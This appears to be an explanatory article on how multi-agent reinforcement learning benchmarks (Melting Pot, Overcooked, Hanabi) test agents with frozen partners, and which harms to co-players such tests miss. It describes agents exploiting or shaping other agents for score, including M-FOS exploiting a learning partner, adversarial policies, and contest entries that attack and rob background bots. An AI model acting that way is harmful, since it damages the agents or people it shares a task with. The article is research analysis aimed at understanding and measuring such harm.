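# What multi-agent benchmarks with fixed held-out partners cannot see: harm to co-players that learn

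## What are frozen and learning co-players, and how can one agent harm another?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. Applications include automated trading, driving and team games. A trained agent will eventually meet others it has never played with, so researchers test it with held-out partners, which it never met during training, and keep those partners fixed during the test. They do this in Melting Pot, a suite of small simulated worlds, and usually in the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. The agent under test is the focal agent, any other agent in the environment is a co-player (whether partner or opponent), and the co-players that a benchmark supplies are its background population. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) observed in *The Good Shepherd* that most evaluation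 of artificial agents had used "fixed, non-learning co-players".

An agent can score well with every fixed partner it is tested with, and leave none of them worse off, yet still harm a partner that keeps learning. Over a long pairing, the agent's behaviour can change what that partner learns and so leave it worse off than it would have been with other agents.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of such a loss. In its repeated game, a player gets −1 per round if both sides cooperate and −2 if neither does. Lu and colleagues paired an ordinary learner with M-FOS, a program trained to maximise its own payoff over the whole course of its partner's learning. The learner averaged −2.14 with M-FOS, compared with −1.98 with another ordinary learner. It could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by never cooperating, which requires no learning. Lu and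 colleagues paired M-FOS only with partners that adapt, so their experiment does not show how M-FOS would have performed with fixed partners.

### Games, policies and returns

The standard model of agents in a shared environment is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all agents' actions. At every step, all agents act at once, the state changes, and each agent receives its own reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end. In many environments, an agent sees only part of the state.

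A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given what the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. The return is the total reward that an agent collects over an episode. Often later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent's expected return depends on its own policy and everyone else's, so which policy is best generally depends on the other agents' policies. A best response is a policy with the highest expected return against a given set of policies for the others. When every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, the policies form a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. A game can have several equilibria. For example, if two agents each choose A or B, and each gets a return of 10 if their choices match and nothing otherwise,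 then both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B.

Self-play means training an agent against copies of itself. Albrecht and colleagues also record a looser use, in which all the agents train with the same learning algorithm. An agent that has only played its own copies may do very poorly with anyone who plays differently, which is a major reason for testing with held-out partners.

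### The prisoner's dilemma

One game is enough to show most of what matters here. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player scores 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the other cooperates, defecting scores 0 and cooperating scores −1; if the other defects, defecting scores −2 and cooperating scores −3. When the game is played once, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

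Repetition changes this, because a player can respond in later rounds to what the other player did earlier. The best-known such policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round, compared with always cooperating. With these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if γ is at least one half.

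Tit-for-tat also shows the difference between parameters and memory. Parameters are the stored numbers that determine a policy, such as the weights of a neural network. Memory is the record of the episode so far. Balaguer and colleagues write a simple policy for the repeated game as five parameters: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If the outcomes are ordered "both cooperated", "only I cooperated", "only the other cooperated", "both defected", tit-for-tat is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Its moves change with what the other player does, but the five numbers stay the same, so it does not learn in the field's usual sense, which is changing the parameters.

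### Why naive learners end in mutual defection

The simplest way to change them is to follow the gradient. After each episode (or batch of episodes) the learner works out in which direction a small change of its parameters would raise its own return, and takes a step that way:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of own return

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent with this update a naive learner. It is naive because its gradient treats the other agent's parameters as constants, as if that agent were a fixed part of the environment, even when the other agent is running the same update. Researchers can compute the gradient exactly in small games, but in larger ones the learner has to estimate it from sampled episodes, which adds noise.

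For a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the arithmetic is short. Let p be the learner's probability of cooperating and q its partner's. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities and collecting terms gives

learner's expected return = −2 − p + 2q

The gradient with respect to p is −1 for any q, so every update lowers p until it reaches zero. By symmetry, the partner's updates do the same to q. If both start at one half with a step size of 0.1, each has an expected return of −1.5. On every update, a learner gains 0.1 from its own step and loses 0.2 from its partner's, so after five updates both returns have fallen to −2. Neither learner updates incorrectly, since each step raises its own return when the partner's policy is held fixed. But each learner's environment keeps changing because the other agents in it are learning too, which the literature calls non-stationarity.

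Learners drift towards defection even though cooperation could in principle benefit them in the repeated game. Suppose a partner responds only to the learner's last move, and let d be how much likelier it is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating now lowers the learner's payoff by 1 and adds an expected 2γd from the next round. It is worthwhile only if d exceeds 1/(2γ), which is slightly over one half when the future counts nearly as much as the present. Tit-for-tat has d = 1, which is above that threshold. For a partner with random initial parameters, d is zero on average, so the gradient points towards defection from most starting points. A partner that is itself learning to defect after every outcome also reciprocates less and less.

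The experiments agree with this. Foerster and colleagues ran pairs of naive learners on exact gradients, and over 50 training runs the pairs settled on defection with an average reward of about −2 per round. The −1.98 that Lu and colleagues report is the same result. It also holds for much more elaborate learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents built on sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, and those that trained only against one another collapsed into mutual defection as well. (When half of the training episodes were against a wide range of fixed opponents, the agents came to cooperate.)

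The drift does not occur with every learning method. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how good each action is instead of following a gradient, and *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives conditions under which two Q-learners arrive at a cooperative policy even when both start by always defecting. The proof relies on self-play. The behavior a pair of agents settles into therefore depends on how they learn as well as on the payoffs.

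### Frozen and learning co-players

A frozen co-player's parameters do not change during the test, though it can still react to what the focal agent does. Tit-for-tat, for example, is frozen but punishes every defection. A learning co-player updates its policy based on its experience with the focal agent, and the procedure it uses to do so is its learning rule. The naive learner's gradient step and Q-learning are both learning rules. A person's way of picking up habits is presumably another, though nobody can write it down.

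The two definitions overlap, because an agent with frozen parameters can still learn in its behaviour. Weis and colleagues froze the weights of one of their trained agents and found that it still worked out what sort of opponent it faced and adjusted its play within a single episode. Tit-for-tat, which remembers one round, does the same to a very small degree. For most of the cases that follow, it is safe to think of a learning co-player as one that updates its parameters between episodes.

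With a frozen co-player, the focal agent's behaviour affects only the current episode. If the co-player learns, that behaviour also affects which policy it brings to the next episode. Balaguer and colleagues built their experiments around this second effect. They held one agent, the "mechanism", fixed while a participant took 50 gradient steps in response to it, and they scored the mechanism over the whole learning trajectory instead of at a single point.

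Influence of this kind can be benign. In another game from Balaguer and colleagues, four participants each decide how much of an endowment to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6, and the mechanism decides how to divide it. The researchers trained the mechanism to raise the participants' welfare. It did better than the sharing rules they compared it with, both for simulated learners and for human players in 236 groups, although they discarded 39% of the responses because so many players dropped out.

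### Direct harm and harm through learning

A driver who stops in the middle of a junction delays everyone behind by a few minutes. The delay would be the same if the other drivers could not learn. This is direct harm, the loss a co-player suffers from what the focal agent does to it when the co-player's policy is held fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator does direct harm by lowering the cooperator's payoff from −1 to −3.

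Harm through learning is loss caused by a change in what the co-player learns. A helper who always supplies the answer can cause this kind of harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with a plain chat interface scored 48% better on the practice problems, but after the researchers took the tool away, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A second version, with prompts designed to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

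In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within 15 minutes. Adults recruited online worked through fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had had access to the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group. That gap is probably too large, because the rule for excluding weak participants removed more of them from the control group. A second experiment with a proper pretest found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%, which is still more than chance would readily explain. The evidence that people also gave up more often is weaker, since skipping rose clearly in the first experiment but the overall difference in the second was not significant.

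Hold the student's skill fixed and the assistant is pure benefit, since a student of any given ability gets more problems right with it than without it. An evaluation that stopped there would have recorded the 48% and nothing else. The loss lies in the skill the student did not acquire, and it came to light only because the researchers let the students learn, then measured them again beside a group that had learned without the tool. (What the right comparison is for a learner turns out to be a hard question in its own right.)

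In practice the two sorts of harm often occur together. According to Lu and colleagues, M-FOS begins with tit-for-tat, which moves the naive learner's parameters towards cooperation. Once the learner cooperates enough, M-FOS alternates between outright defection and a policy that keeps the larger share for itself, and the learner's updates lag behind these switches. Each defection against a cooperating learner is direct harm, but the learner was vulnerable only because it had learned to cooperate. A player that had kept defecting would have lost nothing when M-FOS switched to defection. The learner loses a modest 0.16 per round compared with playing another naive learner, and the result depends on how M-FOS is trained. When Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm instead of a gradient method, the learner averaged −1.69, which is better than it did against another naive learner.

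An agent can harm another without intending to. The driver at the junction may have stalled. Nobody designed GPT-4 to make students worse at mathematics, and M-FOS maximises its own return, with no term in its objective for its partner's loss. Two naive learners each ignore the fact that the other learns, yet they still reduce each other's return to −2.

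## What do Melting Pot, Overcooked and Hanabi tests actually score?

In the usual test on any of the three benchmarks, neither the focal agent nor its held-out co-players train, and the score is an average return over many episodes. The benchmarks differ in where the co-players come from, what the focal agent can remember about them, and whose return goes into the score.

| | Frozen co-players | What the focal agent can remember | Primary score |
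|---|---|---|---|
| **Melting Pot** | Bots that the designers trained for particular behaviours | The current episode | Average return of the focal agents, without the bots |
| **Overcooked** | Imitations of human players, or agents from other training runs | The current episode, if its network has a memory | Return of the whole team |
| **Hanabi** | Agents from other training runs, hand-written bots, or imitations of human players | The current game and, in one protocol, ten sample games | Score of the whole team, out of 25 |

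### Melting Pot

A Melting Pot test is called a scenario, and Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, define it with an equation in words:

substrate + background population = scenario

The substrate is the physical part of the world, meaning the map, the objects and the rules by which they move. The background population supplies the co-players. In the substrate Clean Up, players earn reward by harvesting berries, but the berries grow badly if a river gets too dirty, so each player would rather someone else cleaned it. Developers may train in Clean Up for as long as they like and by any method, but not with the background population, so the test puts their agents in a familiar substrate with unfamiliar co-players.

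Strictly speaking, Melting Pot evaluates a training method, not a single agent. In the 2021 experiments, a training run on a substrate with N seats produced N agents, and each focal seat in the test went to one of them at random. The score is the focal per-capita return:

score = (1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

Here Rᵢ is player i's return, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and m is the number of focal players. The expectation E averages over chance events and over the random choice of policies for each seat. Suppose that two focal agents share a world with six bots and collect 30 and 50. The score is 40 if the bots collect 100 each, and it is still 40 if they collect nothing. (Leibo and colleagues suggest the bots' average return as a secondary metric.)

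Leibo and colleagues chose the focal return as the score because they wanted one clear number for comparing training methods. Adding up everyone's return would not work across the whole suite because some substrates are zero-sum, so the total is always zero, as Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) point out in *Melting Pot 2.0*. To compare substrates with different reward scales, Leibo and colleagues rescale the focal return so that the worst agent in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The agents include one that acts at random and one trained directly on the test scenario, as rough lower and upper bounds.

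Scenarios also differ in who is in the majority. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, usually to test whether the cooperation they developed in training holds up with a few unfamiliar players. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, often to test whether a newcomer can pick up the local conventions. Universalization mode has no bots. The testers copy one policy into every seat to see how well it does when everyone behaves the same way. One training method did well in most scenarios of a substrate about chemical reactions but badly in this mode, because some of its agents had specialised and depended on others to do the rest of the work.

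The bots are also trained with reinforcement learning, so the designers don't have to script every move. A designer decides how a bot should behave and writes a reward for that behaviour, using events that the simulator reports, such as one player eating an apple or zapping another. Focal agents don't have access to this information at test time. If one reward is not enough, the designer trains several simple behaviours and chains them together with a few lines of code. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only if other players are cleaning. The bots train with a mixture of other agents, including some that are likely to resemble future focal agents, because they must also cope with unfamiliar players. The designers then run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots and reject it if it does not behave as intended.

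Melting Pot forbids learning during the test, but agents may remember the current episode. Episodes in the 2021 suite normally last 1,000 steps, so a visitor has time to watch the bots and adjust. The Clean Up bot also responds to what the focal agents do. Because the background policies are fixed, Leibo and colleagues can treat them as part of the environment, which reduces an N-player world to an equivalent one with only the m focal players. A naive learner makes the same simplification when it computes its gradient, but in a Melting Pot scenario the simplification is exact.

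The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. Version 2.0 has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and adds games in which players have different roles. The tests find weaknesses that training scores don't show. In the first version, Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the group's average reward instead of their own. On a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation earns a reward only if others cooperate too, two of these "prosocial" agents did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. With the test bots they scored much closer to random play, because they had only learned to cooperate and the defectors among the bots exploited them.

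### Overcooked

In Overcooked, cooks in a small grid-world kitchen fetch onions, fill pots, plate the soup and deliver it. Each delivery rewards all players equally, so the focal agent and its partner always have the same return, whereas in Melting Pot partners have separate returns that the score leaves out.

Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced the Overcooked benchmark in 2019, along with partners that imitate recorded human play. They built these partners with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person would do next. These human proxies became the most common trained partners in Overcooked tests. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which needs no human data. They trained a population of self-play agents from different random seeds and kept checkpoints (saved copies) from earlier in each run, so that the population included weak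 players as well as strong ones. They then trained the final agent to learn a best response to the whole population.

Both kinds of partner have drawbacks as examiners, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*. Human proxies do not behave quite like humans. Self-play agents are cheap, but if the partners in the test come from the same recipe as the partners in training, the focal agent has in effect seen the exam. ZSC-Eval, the toolkit that Wang and colleagues built in response, produces its partners in a different way. It starts with a large set of reward functions of this form:

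partner's reward = game reward + Σⱼ wⱼ × (1 if event j happens, otherwise 0)

The weights wⱼ reward or penalise a partner for events such as picking up a particular object. The game reward stays in the sum so that no partner sabotages the cooking. For each reward function, Wang and colleagues train a partner together with an approximate best response to it, then choose a subset of partners whose best responses differ as much as possible. They compare best responses because two partners can look quite different and still require the same behaviour from the focal agent, so a test with both would count one skill twice. They also include earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

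The score in ZSC-Eval is a ratio:

best-response proximity = (return of focal agent with partner) ÷ (return of best response with partner)

If the best possible teammate would earn 100 with a weak partner, a focal agent that earns 80 with that partner gets a ratio of 0.8. The same 80 gets 0.4 with a partner for which the best possible teammate would earn 200. Wang and colleagues then average the middle half of the ratios across partners. The ratio accounts for differences in the partners' ability, but it still measures how well the focal agent plays with each partner in its current form.

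Wang and colleagues compared these results with tests on people, ranking five training methods on two kitchen layouts. On Counter Circuit, the ZSC-Eval ranking was identical to the human ranking, while the rankings from human proxies and self-play partners had correlations of 0.6 and 0.1 with the human ranking. On Coordination Ring, the ZSC-Eval and human-proxy rankings both had a correlation of 0.9 with the human ranking. With five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the evidence is encouraging but rather thin.

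A more basic problem is that Overcooked may not test coordination at all. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) noticed that trained agents can fail for trivial reasons. If a human player leaves plates on several counters, an agent may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down, although it can carry out every step of the recipe. The researchers suspected that the agents failed simply because these situations did not come up in training.

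To check this, they trained ten agents separately in self-play and compared each agent's self-play return with its cross-play return, which it gets with partners from the other training runs. Then they trained ten more agents with a wider range of starting positions. They let the separately trained agents play together, saved every tenth state of those episodes, and started later training episodes from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with itself, so the agents had no opportunity to agree on conventions. The difference between self-play and cross-play returns changed as follows:

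| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from saved states |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states, not incompatible conventions, explains most of the failures. That is clearly right for Forced Coordination. Over all five layouts, the gap between self-play and cross-play returns falls by just over half, from 285 to 128, though two of the layouts had no gap to begin with. Most of the gap remains on Coordination Ring, but self-play also improved there, which keeps the gap wide even though the cross-play return doubled from 96 to 198.

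OvercookedV2, the proposed replacement for Overcooked, makes coordination harder to avoid. Agents see only part of the kitchen, the recipe varies, and often only one of the two agents can see which dish to make. In the layouts for "test-time protocol formation", that agent has no reliable way to tell the other what the recipe is, but both find out when a delivery was correct. Two agents that haven't played together before could use this feedback to work out a code. One puts an ingredient on a counter, the other guesses what it means, and a successful delivery confirms the guess. An agent with frozen weights could in principle do this using its memory of the episode.

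None of the methods that Gessler and colleagues tried succeeded. On the simpler of these layouts, ordinary self-play agents averaged 145 when paired with themselves and −81 when paired with each other. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play average, 6, but reached only 35 in self-play. Recordings showed some self-play agents stalling and others repeatedly delivering the wrong dish. This task depends more on mutual adjustment than any other in the Overcooked family, but even here the agents have to adjust without changing their weights.

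### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build five stacks, one for each colour, with cards numbered from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint, which means pointing out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. The team gets a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, and nothing if it makes three mistakes.

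Hanabi players get too few hints to describe every card, so good teams use conventions that let a hint convey more than its literal content. For example, a player who is told that one card is red may infer that it is safe to play, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. Agents that train together can develop much stranger conventions. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained one type of agent that averaged 22.73 points in two-player self-play. Teams of learning agents from different training runs scored only slightly more than zero.

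*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, an agent settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. An agent from another run will probably have settled on a different one, and two strangers who choose among the nine at random can expect only 1/9, about 0.11. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out. Other-Play training finds it by randomly relabelling interchangeable options for the partner, which makes a habit of choosing one particular lever of the nine useless.

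Hu and colleagues define zero-shot coordination as the problem of doing well with a separately trained partner when there is "no time to update a fixed policy". Each partner can assume that the other also prepared for strangers. Ad hoc teamwork is a broader problem, in which teammates can be of any kind and the agent typically has to learn about them while playing. The two literatures share many tests.

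The standard zero-shot test is cross-play. For two agents A and B, and writing J(A, B) for the expected return when A has the first seat and B the second, the cross-play score is

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A, B) + J(B, A)]

Researchers usually train one algorithm from several random seeds and compute the cross-play score for every pair of different agents. They then compare the average with that of self-play, and a large gap means that the agents rely on conventions from their own training. Both agents in a cross-play game are frozen, and either can count as the focal agent.

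Different seeds are a convenient stand-in for different developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using the card game Yokai rather than Hanabi. They varied implementation details of Other-Play, such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, so the substitution seems reasonable for that method.

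But partners trained with the same algorithm are still similar to each other, and a Hanabi score depends a great deal on who the partners are. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, agents trained with Other-Play averaged 23.98 points in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, but only 12.18 in teams with a bot that imitates humans. For this reason, many papers use several kinds of partner. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) supplements the usual self-play, cross-play and imitation tests with bots that have distinct hinting conventions, including one that almost always gives hints about numbers.

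Bard and colleagues' proposed protocol for ad hoc teams specifies what the focal agent can remember. Before the test game, the agent receives ten games that its future teammates have played among themselves. It then joins them for one game, after which the testers reset it so that it retains nothing for the next trial. Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials with each team. Only the focal agent can study the other side beforehand, and the two sides never play a second game that builds on the first.

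The most careful human-like Hanabi test so far is the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* by Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025). They trained networks to imitate human players using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community. In most three-player games, the networks trained only by imitation lost all their lives and so scored zero. The researchers therefore continued the training with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for departing from the human style. In two-player games they had not seen, the resulting proxies still predicted the human move 63% of the time. Nobody had yet compared them with people in live play.

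The proxies then keep fixed behaviour for the whole test. Like tit-for-tat, they can still react within a game, for example when a partner's move breaks their conventions. But any adaptation between games is one-sided, since only the AI agent's developers have data to learn from: 3,079 human games that the researchers released. Each candidate agent plays 1,000 games with the proxies, and the main score is the average number of points per game. On the first two-player leaderboard, an agent trained with off-belief learning, which uses no human data, came top with 21.04. An ordinary self-play agent got 10.16, and the proxies playing among themselves got 22.76.

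### Why fixed partners remain standard

Partners of this kind are still the norm in late 2026. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library released in September, calls evaluation with a held-out set of teammates "standard" practice for ad hoc teamwork, and defines an agent's score as its average return over such a set. The library supplies ready-made teammates for Overcooked, Hanabi and a food-collecting game. Some follow hand-written rules, and others come from reinforcement learning or human data. Like ZSC-Eval, it divides each return by an estimate of the best return possible with that teammate. In the library's own benchmark study, some agents exceeded the estimated maximum, so the researchers revised it upwards.

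*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent by task reward with fixed partners in all three of its benchmarks. The agent tries to infer where an out-of-sight partner is and what it will do next. It played with 12 held-out partners in each layout of a burrito-making game, 12 more in a version of Overcooked, and three official bots in a Melting Pot mining game. It had the highest average reward in all of them, for example 213.5 in the mining game against 171.3 for the runner-up. In a separate test, 66 people played the burrito game with three different agents. They were the only partners in the study who could learn from one episode to the next, and the study again measured task reward, along with the participants' ratings and rankings.

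There are good reasons to test with frozen partners. A frozen partner plays the thousandth game with the same policy as the first, and another laboratory can repeat the test with an identical copy. Human partners are harder to work with. Bard and colleagues mention that it is difficult to recruit enough players and that fatigue affects them. They also noticed that people in online Hanabi rooms often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the data.

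Computing speed matters just as much, because training methods are sensitive to random seeds and settings, and a fair comparison requires many runs. The JaxAHT researchers trained 300 copies of one agent on a single graphics card in about two hours, and they estimate that the older software would have taken more than 200 hours. They could therefore tune every method on the same budget, and they found that no method was best on all tasks. Some older methods did surprisingly well, possibly because they had been tuned less carefully in earlier comparisons. Such a finding depends on testing every method with the same teammates. When each research group builds its own, a difference between two published scores may only reflect a difference between the teammates.

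Fixed partners also make it easier to tell why a score is low. In Hanabi games with three or more players, Bard and colleagues recommend filling all the other seats with copies of one agent, because partners unfamiliar with each other might miscommunicate through no fault of the focal agent. If partners adapted, a low score could similarly come from the focal agent's play or from what its partners had learned. Unless researchers reset the partners after each test, the next agent would also face partners changed by the previous one.

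## Which harms can a test with frozen partners detect?

A test with frozen partners can detect a good deal of direct harm, as long as each co-player has its own return and the evaluators report it. In Melting Pot, for example, each bot collects its own rewards, and the simulation records them. If a focal agent robs a bot, the loss appears in the record even though the bot learns nothing from it.

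### Measuring the effect on the bots

Leibo and colleagues proposed two measures for this. The background per-capita return is the bots' average return. It is meant to catch side effects, where focal agents do well themselves but damage others, and Leibo and colleagues thought it might hint at how trained agents would affect people. The other measure, background positive-income equality, describes how evenly the bots' returns are spread:

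Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺|) ÷ (2n Σᵢ rᵢ⁺)

Here n is the number of bots and rᵢ⁺ is bot i's return, with negative returns counted as zero. The part subtracted from 1 is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Q is 1 when all bots earn the same. When a single bot earns everything, the formula gives 1/n, which is one half for two bots, and not 0 as Leibo and colleagues state.

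Neither measure is enough on its own. Q stays the same if a focal agent halves every bot's return, and the average can rise even though one bot loses heavily. Q is also the same whether a bot's return is −50 or 0, so it misses some of the worst outcomes.

In an appendix, Leibo and colleagues tried both measures on the selfish and prosocial versions of three training methods. They left out the zero-sum substrates, where the focal agents' effect on the bots is negative by definition, and resident-mode scenarios, which have too few bots for a good sample. In the remaining scenarios, bots earned more on average with the prosocial version of each method, which is unsurprising given that version's training objective.

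The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking substrates, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task properly and so made poor partners. An agent that shares in everyone's reward is rewarded for other agents' work, so it may learn to do little itself. Prosocial agents usually did not make the bots' returns less equal either. In Chicken, however, the bots' average return rose a lot while inequality rose slightly, probably because only some of the bots found a prosocial agent to exploit.

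Prosocial agents did worse overall than selfish ones on the main score, so choosing agents by that score alone would tend to favour those that leave the bots worse off. The appendix does not show how the bots would have done without any focal agents, because it compares focal populations only with each other, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the main score.

### Five kinds of harm

The scenario descriptions in Melting Pot 2.0 (Agapiou et al.) show which harms these measures could detect. The table gives one scenario for each kind of harm.

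| Harm | Scenario | What the bots lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking resources** | Territory: Inside Out, visiting tolerant neighbours | Players earn income from walls painted in their colour. A visitor that paints over the bots' walls takes that income. |
| **Exploiting a fixed weakness** | Coins, with a partner that always cooperates | Each coin of the partner's colour earns the focal agent 1 and costs the partner 2. The partner never retaliates. |
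| **Breaking a convention** | Allelopathic Harvest, visiting bots that plant green berries | Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so planting red slows the green harvest. |
| **Free riding** | Externality Mushrooms, visiting cooperators | The bots eat mushrooms that reward all five players. The visitor can eat mushrooms that reward only itself. |
| **Unequal treatment** | Chicken, visiting a mixture of aggressive and peaceful bots | The visitor yields to the aggressive bots and takes advantage of the peaceful ones. |

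The loss is easy to calculate in some of these. Allelopathic Harvest has 348 berry plants, and the chance that a berry ripens on a given step is 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. If all the plants are green, a berry takes about 575 steps to ripen on average. If the visitors turn a sixth of the plants red, a green berry takes about 690 steps on average. In Externality Mushrooms, a green mushroom is worth 2, split equally among the five players, so each gets 0.4. A red one gives 1 to whoever eats it. A visitor that eats a red mushroom instead of a green one gains 0.6 and deprives each bot of 0.4.

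Chicken shows what the equality measure, Q, can add. When two peaceful players ("doves") meet, each gets 3. When a "hawk" meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. Two hawks get nothing. A visitor earns most by playing hawk against doves and dove against hawks. If it does this with one bot of each type, the dove bot gets 2 and the hawk bot gets 5, so Q is 0.79. If the visitor played dove with both, the bots would get 3 and 5, and Q would be 0.88. Most of the inequality in this example comes from the bots' own strategies, so a low Q does not by itself show that the focal agent is at fault.

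In every scenario in the table except Allelopathic Harvest, the focal agent raises its own score by doing the harm, as the designers knew. In their notes on Coins, Agapiou and colleagues recommend ignoring coin colour when the partner always cooperates, and Leibo and colleagues describe exploitation as the objective of a rational visitor to a group of unconditional cooperators. A high focal return in such a scenario is therefore evidence that the agent harmed the bots. Rescaling the scores can obscure this evidence. The trained agents in the 2.0 benchmark seemed to do well on Coins only because the random agent used for comparison did so badly. Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

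The bots' returns matter most when the harm doesn't benefit the focal agent. In Boat Race, two players share a boat and can either paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat advances one place every three steps. If either flails, the boat has a 10% chance of advancing on each step, and a player who paddles while the other flails receives a penalty of 0.5. When a focal agent flails beside a paddling bot, the bot takes large losses, but the main score shows only that the agent earned somewhat less than it could have.

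Frozen bots can also spread harm among themselves. In one Chicken scenario, seven bots play dove until they meet a hawk, then play hawk for the rest of the episode. If the visitor plays hawk once, the bot it met will play hawk against the others, which then switch to hawk too. When two of these bots meet, each now gets 0 instead of 3. This is still direct harm, because each bot follows the same fixed policy throughout and all seven start the next episode as doves.

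The harms a test can detect depend on the bots as well as on the measure, because some bots earn little or nothing whatever the visitors do. In one Territory: Rooms scenario, the bots never move or claim a wall. A visitor can remove them all from the game and take the whole map, but the bots' return is zero either way. Clean Up has a group of altruistic bots that clean the river and rarely eat, so their return is always low. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the visitors maximise total welfare there by eating the apples.

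### Searching for a weakness

A weakness may also go unnoticed because no focal agent happens to find it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave and colleagues searched for weaknesses deliberately. They took agents that other researchers had trained by self-play to control simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests, such as one robot trying to run past another. They froze these agents and trained an opponent against each one.

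The opponents learned to win reliably without playing well. Many moved seemingly at random or collapsed on the ground, and the victim, faced with positions unlike those in its training, often fell over without being touched. Victims did better against these opponents when the researchers hid the opponent's position from them. The games were zero-sum, so the opponent's win rate directly measured the harm to the victim.

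In Melting Pot, agents called "exploiters" train directly on a test scenario, against its frozen partners. Ordinary focal agents do not, so they may miss a serious weakness in those partners. If an agent does no harm in the test, this shows only that it did not find or use such a weakness.

### What happened when people competed on the score

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition held in 2023. The organisers wanted to promote cooperative intelligence, which they defined as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", and they chose scenarios that allowed both. But they ranked the entries only by focal per-capita return, across 51 held-out scenarios in four substrates. Of the 23 teams in the final phase, eight beat the best earlier baseline.

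The organisers then looked at the background bots' returns for the top 12 teams. Teams with high focal returns often had poor background returns, particularly if they had written their agents' rules by hand, as the winning team did for all four substrates.

Its agents for Territory: Rooms began each episode with a fixed sequence of turns and bursts of paint, and treated any neighbour that did not do the same as a bot. They painted over the bots' walls, and from step 70 they broke through walls to reach more territory. They also attacked bots within reach, using the delay before a bot could fire again. Two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode. Another leading team used trained networks, but also had its agents paint in a recognisable pattern so that they could tell each other from the bots.

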